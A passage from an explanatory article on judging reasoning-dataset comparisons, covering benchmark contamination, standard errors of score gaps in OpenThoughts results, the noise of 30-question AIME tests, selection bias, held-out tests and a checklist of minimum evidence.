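It is debatable whether all of these count as contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues include any example that teaches enough to solve a test problem, even if the example is more general than the problem, and any good set of Python lessons would cover most of MBPP. When they trained Olmo 3 on reworked MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it had apparently learned something about programming. Training on reworked MuSR questions did not raise scores on a related detective-story test, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test anyway. They recommend reporting a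 related control benchmark on which the model does clearly better than chance. If the target score rises but the control score doesn't, the gain is probably narrow.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Guha and colleagues publish a standard error with each OpenThoughts average, an estimate of how much the score would typically vary if they reran the tests. If two scores have standard errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}$. A gap smaller than about twice this value could easily be due to chance. The table applies this calculation to some of their results.

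| Comparison | Scores | Gap | Standard error of gap | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst programming source | 38.8, 21.6 | 17.2 | 0.7 | 24 |
| Two programming sources and sixteen | 41.3, 36.4 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 8.7 |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as mathematics teacher | 44.2, 41.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as programming teacher | 44.2, 42.3 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Two programming sources and one | 41.3, 39.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
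| Sixteen answers per science question and one | 36.2, 35.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Best and second-best programming source | 38.8, 38.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The last three gaps are too small to show a difference. The other gaps are also less certain than they look, because the errors come from testing one trained student several times. Retraining on the same examples in a different order gives a slightly different student. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds, and the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would indicate. But in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs differed by only about 0.3 points, so a developer has to measure this variation for each setup.

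If retraining moved each OpenThoughts score by a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap between the two programming teachers would be only 1.2 times its standard error, while the gap between using two sources and using sixteen would be 3.2 times. QwQ-32B's advantage also appeared in mathematics and science and in another group's experiments, which makes it more believable than the programming result alone would.

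### The noise in a 30-question test

AIME benchmarks usually combine the year's two exams, which gives 30 questions. If a student model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of its score in a single run is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 30}$, or 9 percentage points. In practice, a model answers some questions correctly almost every time and others almost never, which reduces the variation between runs, but it is still large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points.

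Guha and colleagues average ten runs for AIME, which cuts the 9 points to about 3. But *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can disagree. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested the same copy of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 three times, with eight attempts per question, and got 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. With 32 attempts per question, *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* still found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points.

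More runs cannot make up for having so few questions. A student model that always solves half of all AIME-style problems and never solves the rest would get the same score every time on a given set of 30, but its score on a different set could easily be 9 points higher or lower. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* found that scores varied widely across AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, with most models doing much worse on those from 1994 and 2025. Testing two students on the same questions cancels some of this variation, but one student's training data may still happen to suit those 30 questions better.

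### Choosing a recipe on one set of tests and reporting another

A developer who tries many recipes and reports the best score tends to overstate it, because the winning recipe was often also lucky. If the 27 programming sources in OpenThoughts had all been equally good, and each score had a random error of 1 point, the highest score would have been about 2 points too high on average. The real differences between the sources were much larger, so luck explains little of that ranking. But after more than 1,000 experiments, the chosen recipe can also fit the benchmarks used to choose it better than it fits other tasks.

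A *held-out test* is one that developers do not look at until they have made all their choices. Guha and colleagues used eight benchmarks to build OpenThoughts 3 and held out four: AIME 2025, a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the school competition HMMT, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenThinker3-7B led R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by an average of 12.7 points on the eight benchmarks and 12.0 on the four held-out ones, so there is little sign that choices made using the eight benchmarks inflated its lead.

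Its lead over Nemotron-Nano-8B, the next-best model in the comparison whose training data is public, was 0.7 points on the eight benchmarks and 5.1 on the held-out ones. Most of the 5.1-point lead came from a 16-point gap on HMMT, which has only 30 questions.

Three of the held-out tests are similar to benchmarks the team had used to make its choices. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, where the training did not help. Held-out tests protect against lucky choices, but they must include different kinds of task to show how widely a dataset helps.

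New tests also protect against leaks. If a competition is held after the dataset is finished and the teacher model is trained, its questions cannot be in the dataset or the teacher's training data. Yang and colleagues recommended such one-time exams in 2023. The protection is temporary because later datasets can include the questions.

### The minimum evidence

To call one dataset better than another, a developer needs at least the following:

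- **The same base model, training settings and test software for both datasets**, and a second base model if the claim is about datasets in general.
- **Repeated training.** With three training runs per dataset and a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the gap has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it should be at least 1.6 points. With one run each, it should be about 2.8 points.
- **The same decontamination for both datasets**, using a method that catches paraphrases. Otherwise the dataset with more leaks has an advantage.
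- **A held-out test with known answers**, preferably newer than both datasets and with hundreds of questions. Several small tests together can serve instead.
- **For claims about conversation, a judge that is not the teacher.** It should see the answers in both orders, and the scores should adjust for length. People should also check a sample for factual errors.

If the gap between two datasets is smaller than the margin of error, or appears only on the tests used to build one of them, a developer should treat them as equal and choose by cost or licence.
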